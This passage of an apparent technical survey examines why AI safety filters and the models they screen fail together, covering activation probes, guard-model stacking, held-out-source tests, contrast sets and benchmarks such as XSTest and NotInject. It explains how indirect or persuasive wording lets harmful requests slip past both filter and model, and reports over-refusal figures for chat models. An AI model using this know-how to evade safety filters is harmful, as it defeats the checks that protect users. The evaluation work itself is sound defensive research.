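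The requests that get through can differ a great deal between models. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested the same prompts on seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Of the prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one model, only 3.5% drew one from all seven. A developer therefore has to measure a filter's recall on answered requests separately for each model it will protect.

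### The harm reading inside the model and the filter

Karne then looked for the effect of wording in Gemma's activations. Subtracting the average activations for 100 harmless prompts from those for 100 harmful ones gives a direction, and a new request's position along that direction is its "harm reading". Karne measured it in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary prompts. For the 344 requests, the softer wording that Gemma answered had a reading 3.8 standard deviations lower, on average, than the blunt wording. Among indirect requests, the average reading was 3.1 for those Gemma refused and 1.2 for those it answered. Latent Guard uses the same direction and flags readings above 2.1, which is between the two averages.

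The same thing happened inside Qwen3Guard, which has its own weights and never receives Gemma's activations. A harm reading built the same way fell by 2.1 standard deviations on the 344 requests. The reading in Llama Guard 3 also rose with blunter wording.

As with Demirkiran and Ernstberger's markers, this correlation need not be causal, so Karne intervened. For half of the requests, Karne subtracted Qwen3Guard's activations on the indirect version from those on the blunt version and averaged the differences to get an explicitness direction. Karne then took the indirect requests from the other half that Gemma answers and added a shift in this direction to the filter's activations on them, leaving the text unchanged. A shift of size 1 is the average distance between the indirect and blunt versions of a request.

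| Size of shift | Explicitness direction | Same, with the harm direction removed | Direction from harmless prompts | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The figures are the shares of requests that Qwen3Guard flagged. The column for harmless prompts matters most, because Karne computed its direction from 450 ordinary WildChat prompts, each in an indirect, a direct and a blunt version. Those prompts contain nothing harmful, so the direction can only reflect how they are phrased. Yet it raised the share of requests flagged from a quarter to nearly all. It also raised the harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, so this filter treats bluntness by itself as harm.

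In the third column, removing the harm direction from the shift left about half of its effect at small sizes and more at full size. Either some of the influence of wording doesn't pass through the harm reading, or harm has more than one direction in the filter's activations, as other research on safety behaviour suggests. The harm direction also accounts for only part of Qwen3Guard's verdict. Used as a filter by itself, it would catch 13% of the indirect requests that Gemma answers, half as many as Qwen3Guard does.

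Karne steered only one filter, and only on harmful requests. The case would be considerably stronger if the same shift also made Qwen3Guard flag harmless requests. Filters that Karne trained on all three wordings caught far more of the requests Gemma answers, which gives some further support.

### Stacking filters

A company that distrusts one filter can add a second and block whatever either one flags. Karne tried all 21 pairs of the seven filters on the 344 requests. With each filter at its own threshold, the best pair was WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which passed 108 requests, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair flagged 1.8% of ordinary prompts instead of 1%. With its threshold lowered to flag the same 1.8%, gpt-oss-safeguard alone passed 116 requests, only eight more than the pair.

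At an equal false-positive rate, stacking filters usually made screening worse. When a pair could together flag only 1% of ordinary prompts, each filter needed a stricter threshold, and the best pair let through 163 requests. All seven filters together let through 184. Averaging two filters' scores, instead of blocking when either one flags a prompt, beat the best single filter for only one of the 21 pairs, again WildGuard with gpt-oss-safeguard, which let through 133.

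Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their failures were unrelated. The excess was small, at most 23 of 344 requests, and was not the main reason stacking failed. At the 1% limit, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together passed 153 requests. They would still have passed 149 if their failures had been unrelated, because both filters miss too many softly worded requests at thresholds that strict.

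A shared wording cue would also produce a small excess here, because all 344 requests are in soft wording when Gemma answers them, so the cue hardly varies. If soft wording makes every filter more likely to fail, the filters' failures will look strongly related in a mixture of blunt and soft requests but much less related among the soft ones alone.

The layers of a stack do share more misses on a broader mixture of cases. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters that approve or block AI agents' actions, using 560 actions that the filters should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their failures were unrelated, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but they both missed the same 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% alone. The rules and one of the judges both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected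 if their failures were unrelated. Adding the rules to that judge therefore helped more than adding the second language model, although the rules also missed 53% of the cases in a set from a field they were not written for.

Yang could not determine why the judges fail together. Some actions are hard for any judge, which accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted misses. A shared cue may or may not explain the rest.

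### A follow-up on fifteen models

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested filters that read activations on 15 open models from four developers. They used 2,248 reworded requests, some harmful but phrased persuasively or informally, and others harmless but containing alarming words. On held-out prompts from the training sources, the activation filters all had an AUC of at least 0.998, and even a classifier that only counts words and word pairs reached 0.96 to 0.98. On the reworded requests, the original version of Latent Guard, one of the activation filters, fell to a median of 0.62, below the word counter's 0.75, so the in-distribution scores had not predicted which of the two would do better.

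Mishra and colleagues compared two places where a filter can read a model's activations, the last token of the user's request and the last token before the reply begins. To find out what each reading reflects, they looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered, because a reading that reflects only the prompt can't match both models' decisions. Their statistic is 0 for such a reading and about 0.45 for the model's own probability of starting with a refusal. Latent Guard scored 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply.

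One harmless prompt asked for synonyms of "happy" that the writer could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered it, but Latent Guard wrongly flagged it over the word "murder" when reading the model's activations at the end of the request. Gemma-3-12B refused the prompt, and Latent Guard flagged it only when reading the activations just before the reply, where it repeated the model's mistake.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that Karne's explanation fits readings at the end of the request, where the filter responds to wording much as the model does. Just before the reply, a filter fails with the model because it reads the model's decision, which requires no shared cue from training. Karne's own probe results are consistent with this account. For a linear probe at layer 29, the ratio of recall on refused indirect requests to recall on answered ones was 2.7 at the request's last token and 3.8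 at the last token before the reply.

The copying is useful because a continuous reading of the model's decision also picks up near-refusals. Just before the reply, Latent Guard caught 44% of the reworded harmful requests, while the models refused 32%, at the same rate of false alarms. Most of the gain probably isn't extra protection, since the researchers identified refusals by searching for set phrases, and a language model found harmful help in only 13 of 135 responses that the search had classed as answers. That problem also makes it hard to compare Karne's ratios between refused and answered requests with the follow-up's, which were 4.1 to 6.4 for readings just before the reply.

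The two studies disagree about how much rewording harms Llama Guard 3's ranking of requests. In Karne's test, its AUC fell from 0.99 on blunt requests to 0.70 on indirect ones, so softer wording damaged its ranking as well as its verdicts. Mishra and colleagues found that rewording lowered its AUC by at most 0.03, and that it beat every version of Latent Guard that reads at the end of the request. However, of the requests it flagged in plain wording, it flagged only 11% once a persuasive argument surrounded them. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that Karne's indirect versions avoid naming the harm, whereas a persuasive argument may leave the plain words of the request in place.

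Other kinds of rewording may matter much less. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested filters for AI agents on instructions with typos, in several writing styles and in a human paraphrase. For general-purpose filters, none of these changed more than 1.4% of verdicts beyond the control rate. These changes alter style and spelling without necessarily making the aim less explicit, so the findings don't contradict Karne's result, but they suggest that explicitness matters more than wording in general. Translation changed more verdicts than paraphrase for every filter whose verdicts changed at all. Karne's requests are all single messages in English, so they can't show whether a filter and a model also fail together in other languages, or when someone reveals an aim gradually over a long conversation.

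## Holding out a whole data source instead of random rows

A random split hides a shortcut because its test items come from the same process as the training items. Most safety corpora combine datasets that different people collected for different purposes, so developers can often avoid this problem by holding out one whole dataset as the test set. This requires no new prompts. A shortcut that works in the other datasets but not in the held-out one will then lower the score.

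### How the test works

In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the developer goes through these steps:

1. Set aside every example from one source.
2. Train the filter on all the other sources.
3. Score the filter on the source that it has never seen.
4. Repeat for each source, training a new filter every time.

With K sources D₁, …, D_K, this gives K scores,

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the filter trained without source i and M is a measure such as accuracy.

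Suppose a corpus has five sources with 2,000 prompts each. Five-fold cross-validation and a leave-one-dataset-out test both train on 8,000 prompts and test on 2,000. But in cross-validation, the 2,000 test prompts include about 400 from each source, and the filter has trained on the other 1,600 from that source. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024), a study of heart recordings, explains that this makes cross-validation overestimate performance on new sources. Holding out a source has a smaller bias in the other direction, because each test filter trains on one fewer source than the final filter. More folds can't reduce that bias without more sources.

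### Known sources and new ones

The test is standard in other fields. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied it to filters for harmful requests, prompt injections and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). The corpus had 18 datasets and about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which left 17 sources to hold out. The main filter was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the user's message.

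On held-out rows from sources in the training data, the probe's AUC was 0.997. On held-out sources it was 0.912, so the probe ranked a malicious prompt below a harmless one in about 9% of pairs instead of 0.3%. With three other language models, the gap between cross-validation and held-out sources ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six datasets come with official test splits, which allow a comparison by source:

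| Source | Contents | Accuracy, held-out rows | Accuracy, held-out source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Injections and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Office emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
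| SafeGuard | Injections and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Half of the Jayavibhav prompts are malicious, so guessing would score 50% on them. When that source was left out of its training data, the probe lost more than half of its lead over guessing. The two columns use different samples from each source, so small differences between them mean little.

The figure of 0.912 could exaggerate the problem. Fomin pooled the predictions of 17 separately trained probes, whose scores need not be on the same scale, and mismatched scales lower a pooled AUC even if each probe ranks its own source well. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) avoided this in *Latent Undertow* by calculating the AUC within each source. They used five probe designs and 29 datasets, seven of which contained both malicious and harmless prompts. The average AUC on these seven was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design,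 compared with 0.998 for a linear probe in cross-validation. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, the linear probe's recall fell from 97.4% to an average of 38.9%, even with the threshold reset for each held-out source. Mismatched scales therefore don't fully explain the gap. Fomin worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

### Two probes with the same score

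In cross-validation, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B had an AUC of 0.998. Fomin then held out InjecAgent, a dataset of about 1,000 prompts that hide an attacker's instruction in a tool's output. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of them and the Qwen probe caught none.

This resembles underspecification, because the two probes had nearly equal held-out scores but behaved completely differently elsewhere. However, D'Amour and colleagues changed only the random seed, whereas these probes read different networks. Fomin also chose the layer for each network by its score on held-out sources. Refitting either probe with a new seed would change nothing, because the fitting method always gives the same weights for the same data. This comparison shows that a developer can't use cross-validation to choose which network to build on, but it doesn't show that a single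 pipeline could have produced both results.

David and colleagues compared five designs that all used Llama-3.1-8B and the same training data. All five were over 99% accurate in cross-validation, but their recall on InjecAgent was 100%, 90%, 56%, 36% and 7%. The design with 7% recall had the best average accuracy across all the held-out sources.

InjecAgent contains only malicious prompts, so AUC can't be computed on it, and Fomin used a fixed threshold of 0.5. The Qwen probe may have ranked these prompts above harmless ones and still scored them all below 0.5. The Llama probe's best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across sources. Perfect recall on a purely malicious source is also weak evidence, because a probe that flags everything would achieve it. David and colleagues' linear probe caught all of InjecAgent, but it also flagged 93% of xLAM, a set of harmless tool calls, when xLAM was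 the held-out source. It may have learned to treat tool calls in general as malicious.

### Recognising the source

A filter can do well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. Six of Fomin's 17 sources are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so for those eleven the source determines the label. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the source from a prompt's activations, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing among 18 datasets. Given each source's size and mix of labels, always predicting the source's majority label would be right on about 90% of the corpus. The probe's score was near-perfect, so it must also have separated malicious from harmless prompts within the mixed sources.

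The benchmark that Harsh and colleagues used to compare filters has a similar flaw. All 35,938 of its harmless texts come from a single source, and its other three sources contain only harmful texts.

To look for cues tied to particular datasets, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Fomin fitted a linear classifier to these features and refitted it without each dataset in turn. The retention of feature j is

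rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ

where wⱼ is the feature's weight in the full classifier and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. A feature whose weight is 2 in the full classifier and falls to 0.06 without one of the datasets has a retention of at most 0.03. Fomin counted features with a retention below 0.5 as dataset shortcuts.

Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, and on Llama it rises from 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama features were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so checking only whether features correlate with harm would not have flagged them. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was held out.

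Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut, because a feature that detects a real kind of attack will also lose its weight if only one dataset contains that attack.

### Fixes that did not work

Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources. The table shows how much each method changed the score on held-out sources, in percentage points.

| Method | Change |
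|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to name the source | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Giving small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting the 22 shortcut features to zero (on Gemma) | +0.7 |

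None of the methods comes close to eliminating a gap of 8 points or more. Fomin tuned them only moderately, so with more tuning one of them might close more of the gap.

In tests of the second method, removing 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify the source must also carry some information about harm. This overlap makes the problem hard. Removing the source-identifying directions raised accuracy on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, by 21.4 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4 points.

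Fomin also removed the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier. Its average AUC on mixed held-out sources went from 0.867 to 0.866, so Fomin doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap. Fomin's explanation is that other features carry the same cues. Another possibility is that much of the gap has nothing to do with shortcuts. A held-out source may contain a type of attack that appears nowhere else in the corpus, or its creators may have drawn the line between malicious and harmless differently. A low score on a new source shows that a filter did not generalise to it, but finding out why takes another experiment. Feng and colleagues could attribute failures to refusal wording because they added that wording themselves.

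### New prompts for finished filters

Leave-one-dataset-out tests require retraining, which usually only a filter's developer can do. An outsider can instead write new prompts and compare the filter's results on them with its results on public ones. Young (2025) did this for ten public filters in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, using 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2, a filter from IBM, fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%.

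The two sets have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts, which distorts these comparisons. The new set has 135 harmful and 10 harmless prompts, while the public set has about 800 harmful and 500 harmless. A filter that rarely flags anything gets most harmless prompts right, so it looks much better on the public set. Recall on the harmful prompts alone can be estimated from Young's totals, but the last column gives a range because Young does not break down the results on the ten harmless new prompts.

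| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

These figures are approximate, because Young's counts by source add up to 1,545 prompts instead of the stated 1,445. Llama Guard 3 lost 26 points of accuracy, but its recall hardly changed, so the fall came almost entirely from the different mix of classes. Granite Guardian's small loss probably has the same cause. The falls for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and far exceed the 8.2-point margin Young gives for the new prompts.

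The experiment doesn't establish why these two filters did so much worse. Young names leaked training data and a shift between the two sets of prompts as possible causes, and the new prompts may also simply be harder. The data cannot separate these explanations:

- **Leakage.** The public prompts may have been in the filters' training data. This does happen. The developers of a Polish filter described in *Baszta* (2026) searched its training data for a public benchmark and found 899 of the benchmark's 900 rows. An exact search finds only copies, though. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes leaked items from leaked distributions, where the test item is new but follows a familiar template.
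- **Shift.** The new prompts put requests into business or research settings, while many public ones state the harm openly. A filter that relies on blunt wording would do worse on them even if it had never seen the public prompts.
- **Difficulty.** Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. Some may be hard for any judge. One printed example asks which security measures protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), a question that many harmless users would ask.

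A second set of new prompts, written to imitate the public ones, would help separate these explanations. If Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of them, leaked items could not explain its high public score, leaving shift and difficulty as possible explanations. If it caught far fewer, leakage would be the more likely one.

### Cues that every source shares

Holding out a source exposes only those cues that differ between sources. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran such a test on AgentDojo data, using 1,220 labelled steps taken by AI agents in four domains, including banking. They built a deliberately crude diagnostic, a lookup table that records whether each tool's steps are usually safe or unsafe. The table's F1 was 0.901 in cross-validation with all four domains in the training data, but fell to 0.495 when they held out one domain at a time.

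Most of that fall occurs because only 17.3% of the steps in a held-out domain use a tool whose name occurs in the other domains. The table labels every unfamiliar tool safe, so it missed all 209 unsafe steps that used one. Even for familiar names, it did no better than chance, flagging 137 of 143 unsafe steps but also 64 of 68 safe ones. Holding out a domain therefore exposes the reliance on tool names that raised the table's cross-validation score.

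Holding out domains cannot, however, reveal a filter's reliance on the marker around untrusted text. The marker appears in all 352 unsafe steps, whatever their domain, and in 321 of the 868 safe ones, so a rule that flags every step with the marker has perfect recall on each held-out domain. To measure reliance on the marker, the researchers had to edit it, and they used a harmless formatting change as a placebo.

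Wording can also be a cue that data sources share. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that scored 99% to 100% on four collections of harmful requests. Controlling for patterns of wording lowered the scores by 63 to 81 points on every collection. Holding out any one collection would still leave the same patterns in the training data, because the other three contain them. Karne likewise found the effect of explicit wording within each of three benchmarks, so holding out one would not have exposed it.

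Word counts alone can carry over to a source the classifier has never seen. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built a simple probe for unsafe content and breaches of written rules, and held out each of 11 sources in turn. The probe's average AUC was 0.728 on the held-out sources, compared with 0.849 when it could learn from the source itself. A classifier that only counts words also averaged 0.728 on the held-out sources. The two did well on different sources, so the probe was not simply counting words.

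When Sadhu and colleagues held out a whole family of sources, either all the safety data or all the compliance data, the probe's AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Fomin saw a similar effect with AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of direct harmful requests. Accuracy averaged 71.1% when one was held out and the other stayed in training, but 44.6% when both were held out. For the other categories of attack, also holding out related sources made almost no difference. The difficulty of the test therefore depends on how a developer groups the sources. Datasets whose creators copied each other's style, or used the same language model to write their prompts, should count as one source.

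Holding out a whole source won't reveal the shortcut if all of the developer's harmful requests are blunt. The harmful requests in every held-out source will be blunt too, so a filter that relies on blunt wording will pass every test.

Holding out a source also doesn't test the screened model. Fomin's Llama probe missed 57% of HarmBench, about 229 of 400 requests, when that source was held out. Fomin did not measure how many of these Llama would have answered, so the number that would have got past both is unknown. Even if a developer counts them, holding out the source makes it new only to the filter. The screened model's safety training may have included it, in which case the model may refuse those requests more reliably than requests new to both.

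## Contrast sets

If every harmful request in a developer's corpus is blunt, no held-out split will contain a polite one, so someone has to write it. A contrast set consists of a test example and small, deliberate edits of it, some of which change the correct label.

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, gave the method its name and tried it on ten datasets. They start from a test example x and consider all texts x′ within a small distance of it, each with its correct label y′:

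{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε}

Here d measures how different two texts are, and ε is the largest difference allowed. A contrast set C(x) is any sample from this collection, usually chosen so that y′ differs from the label of x. A model's contrast consistency is the share of sets in which it labels every item correctly. The published consistency figures count the original example as one of the items.

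Gardner and colleagues had no formula for d that suits ordinary language, so they relied on experts to judge what counts as a small edit. Most of these experts had built the dataset they were editing and knew which abilities it should test. For a dataset of parsed sentences, the ability was working out what a phrase describes. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" describes the eating, while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. An edit took one to three minutes for most datasets, so 1,000 edits took 17 to 50 hours. The experts did not check models' answers while editing, because that would have tailored the edits to one model's mistakes.

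The models they tested date from around 2019, and far better ones have long replaced them. Six of the ten results were:

| Task | Sets | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Does an argument support a claim? (PERSPECTRUM) | 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
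| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions that need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| What does a phrase belong to? (UD English) | 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Low consistency does not always point to a shortcut, because larger sets are harder to get entirely right. An NLVR2 set has about three items, and three independent verdicts with these accuracies would all be right 29% of the time, close to the 30.1% observed. The parsing result is stronger evidence of a shortcut. Each set has two sentences, and with independent errors the parser would get both right in about 30% of sets, but it did so in 17%. If the first score covers the same 150 sentences, the parser got exactly one of the two right in 76% of sets, mostly because it kept the same answer when the meaning changed.

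The models' scores could have fallen because the edited examples are harder. To check, researchers who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original questions and their edited versions from each of four datasets. Their scores were 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions, a much smaller drop than the models'. This check did not cover the parsing data or DROP, where the model's score fell furthest.

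### Other tests with edited or difficult text

Several other tests resemble contrast sets but measure different things. An adversarial example is made by searching for a small change that makes a particular model change its verdict although the correct label stays the same. A paraphrase test also keeps the label, but the rewordings are not chosen for their effect on a model. An ordinary hard test set contains difficult items without matched versions, so a low score does not show which feature caused the errors.

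| Test | Does the edit change the correct label? | Do a model's verdicts guide the choice of text? | Result for a filter that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast set | Usually | No | Fails every set that has both labels |
| Adversarial examples | No | Yes | No harmful text gets through |
| Paraphrase test | No | No | Perfect, since no verdict changes |
| Hard test set | There is no edit | Sometimes | Right on every harmful item |

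The last column shows why a set should count as correct only if every item in it is correct. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) applies the same rule to pairs of prompts, so a model that always refuses fails every pair whose prompts call for different behaviour.

### Why a shared shortcut shows up

A random split hides a shared shortcut when the cue agrees with the label, and a contrast set deliberately breaks that agreement. Suppose a filter's verdict depends only on a cue S, and an edit turns x into x′, changing the correct label but not the cue. The filter gives both texts the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them. On such pairs, its accuracy is 50% and its consistency, the share of pairs it gets entirely right, is 0, whatever it scored on the random split.

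Take an assistant at a university's computing help desk. The rules allow it to help students stop their own programs but not other people's. The label depends on who owns the program, and the cue is the word "kill". Both the filter and the model follow the cue:

| Question | Correct verdict | Filter | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a program I started? | Allow | Flags | Refuses |
| How do I kill a program another student started? | Block | Flags | Refuses |
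| How do I close a program I started? | Allow | Passes | Answers |
| How do I close a program another student started? | Block | Passes | Answers |

The last row is a joint miss. The first row is also an error, but it causes only inconvenience. A test must include both words and both owners to expose both mistakes. Karne's three wordings of each harmful request are a set of this kind in which the cue varies and the label stays fixed.

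### Scoring the filter and the model together

To measure a shared shortcut, a developer runs the filter and the screened model on the same sets and counts the items that get past both. Suppose the help desk writes 100 sets like the one above. They contain 200 forbidden questions, half with "kill" and half with "close". The model answers 5 of the first kind and 40 of the second. Two candidate filters, C and D, have identical scores:

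| | Filter C | Filter D |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden "kill" questions missed | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Forbidden "close" questions missed | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Joint misses with the model | 30 | 12 |
| Joint misses if failures were unrelated overall | about 8 | about 8 |

Filter C is much worse than Filter D in this deployment, but neither its own score nor the model's shows this. All 30 of the "close" questions that Filter C misses are among the 40 that the model answers. Filter D misses 30 at random, and the model answers 12 of those (40%). That is still more than 8, because the milder word makes both systems fail more often. A test containing only "close" questions would hide this effect.

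The editors decide how common each wording is, so these counts can't be used as forecasts for real traffic without the reweighting described earlier.

Few published safety sets have been used to score a filter and a chat model together. HateCheck, NotInject and PIDS-Bench tested filters alone, and XSTest tested chat models alone. Their results still show which cues mislead the layer tested.

### Hate speech and unsafe questions

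In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test cases for hate speech detection, in 29 groups that each test one ability. They chose the abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate. Eighteen groups contain hateful text, and the other eleven contain harmless text made by minimally editing hateful cases, such as by changing "hate" to "love" in a sentence about immigrants.

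They tested two BERT models that they had trained on different collections of tweets, Google's Perspective and a commercial filter called SiftNinja.

| Filter | Hateful cases right | Harmless cases right | Sentences that negate hate right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first collection | 75.5% | 36.0% | 12.8% |
| BERT, second collection | 65.5% | 48.5% | 12.0% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 48.2% | 3.8% |
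| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 86.6% | 96.2% |

The negated sentences say, for example, that no member of some group deserves to die. The two BERT models and Perspective flagged nearly all of them. The error rates alone imply that all three made the same mistake on at least 71% of these sentences, although the BERT models had different training data and Perspective came from another developer. SiftNinja did well on these sentences only because it flagged very little of anything. The BERT models and Perspective were right on 98% to 100% of harmless sentences with profanity and caught 73% to 100% of hateful ones with profanity, so this test gives no sign that swearing was their shortcut.

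*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) offers newer evidence from a keyword list and four learned filters, including two sizes of Qwen3Guard, in 11 languages. In every language, every system flagged at least 20% of the harmless contrast cases or missed at least 20% of the implicit hate. In English, the two best filters scored 0.84 and 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while annotators reached 0.99. Learned filters are much better than keyword lists, but they still do worse than annotators.

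XSTest contains 250 safe questions with alarming words and 200 unsafe contrasts. Röttger and colleagues made the contrasts by minimal edits, for example by replacing the Python process in a question with a person. Either half of the test alone gives a misleading impression. Without a safety prompt, Mistral's 7B model fully answered 98% of the safe questions but also 64% of the unsafe ones. Llama 2, with its original system prompt, at least partly refused every unsafe question but also 60% of the safe ones. If each unsafe question and its safe counterparts count as a set, Mistral handled every question correctly in at most 36% of sets, and Llama 2 did so in at most about half.

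XSTest was not built to include harmful requests in mild wording, where Karne found the joint misses. Its unsafe questions use the same alarming words as its safe ones, so a system that reacts to those words refuses the unsafe questions for the wrong reason. HateCheck does include implicit hate, and the BERT models and Perspective scored 14 to 29 points lower on those cases than on the most explicit ones.

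### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

Prompt injection filters also treat certain words, such as "ignore", as signs of an attack. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found words with a much higher frequency rank in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and had a language model and three people remove irrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini then wrote the NotInject set, 339 harmless prompts that each contain one, two or three of the remaining words, and people checked them. Four open filters classified fewer than 60% of these prompts correctly. Llama Guard 3 and the commercial Lakera Guard did much better on NotInject but caught fewer attacks than they should. Because every prompt in NotInject is harmless, a filter that never flags anything would score 100%, so recall needs a separate test.

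Li and Liu also trained a filter, InjecGuard, that scores 87% on NotInject. To reduce its reliance on single words, they fed it each token in its vocabulary separately, collected those it flagged, and had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless training prompts containing them. They did not train on NotInject, but GPT-4o-mini also wrote that test, apparently with the same instructions, so the test again resembles the training data.

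A later test appears to confirm the suspicion, but it is weak evidence about InjecGuard. *CAPTURE* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) put trigger words from NotInject into realistic questions about shopping, travel and four other subjects. In five of the six subjects, InjecGuard flagged more than 98% of the harmless prompts and missed more than 98% of the attacks. With its verdicts reversed, it would be nearly perfect in those five subjects, so the evaluation may have swapped its labels.

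*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) provides much better evidence that success on a purpose-built set may not carry over. Shire and Kim trained filters on 27,093 prompts and tested them on two kinds of harmless prompts that resemble attacks. They wrote 600 themselves, on subjects such as security education, and chose 872 by topic from public collections of real conversations and instructions. The strongest filter, built on a small language model called DeBERTa, had an F1 of 0.988 on the random held-out test and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts there.

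The researchers then retrained the filters with 419 more harmless prompts similar to the ones they had written. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that the filters flagged, averaged over five training runs.

| Filter | Harmless prompts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Written for the test | 48.1% | 0.1% |
| DeBERTa | From public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | Written for the test | 48.4% | 1.2% |
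| DistilBERT | From public collections | 46.1% | 39.0% |

The extra training almost eliminated false alarms on the written prompts but barely affected false alarms on the public prompts. The 7-point fall for DistilBERT could be chance, since its five runs varied so much. Using between 100 and 419 additional prompts made no consistent difference either. A developer with only the written prompts to test on would have concluded that the problem was solved.

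No threshold gave any of the filters both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. DeBERTa wrongly flagged 59% of harmless prompts that contain an instruction, such as a request to play a role, and 25% of the others. False-positive rates also ranged from 5% to 37% across collections. Style is another possible cue, because GPT-4o-mini had rewritten every harmless training prompt taken from a public collection, while many of the attacks came from public datasets.

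PIDS-Bench is not strictly a contrast set, because its harmless prompts are not edits of particular attacks. The public prompts were also chosen to be difficult, so 31% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in ordinary use.

### Verdicts that change under paraphrase

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six filters, two each from Meta, IBM and Google, on responses and paraphrases of them. A response counts as flipped if at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. Among responses that a filter rated confidently safe, fewer than 1% flipped. Among those it rated confidently unsafe, 36% to 75% flipped, depending on the filter. Those rates probably rest on few responses, and a response with more paraphrases has more chances to flip.

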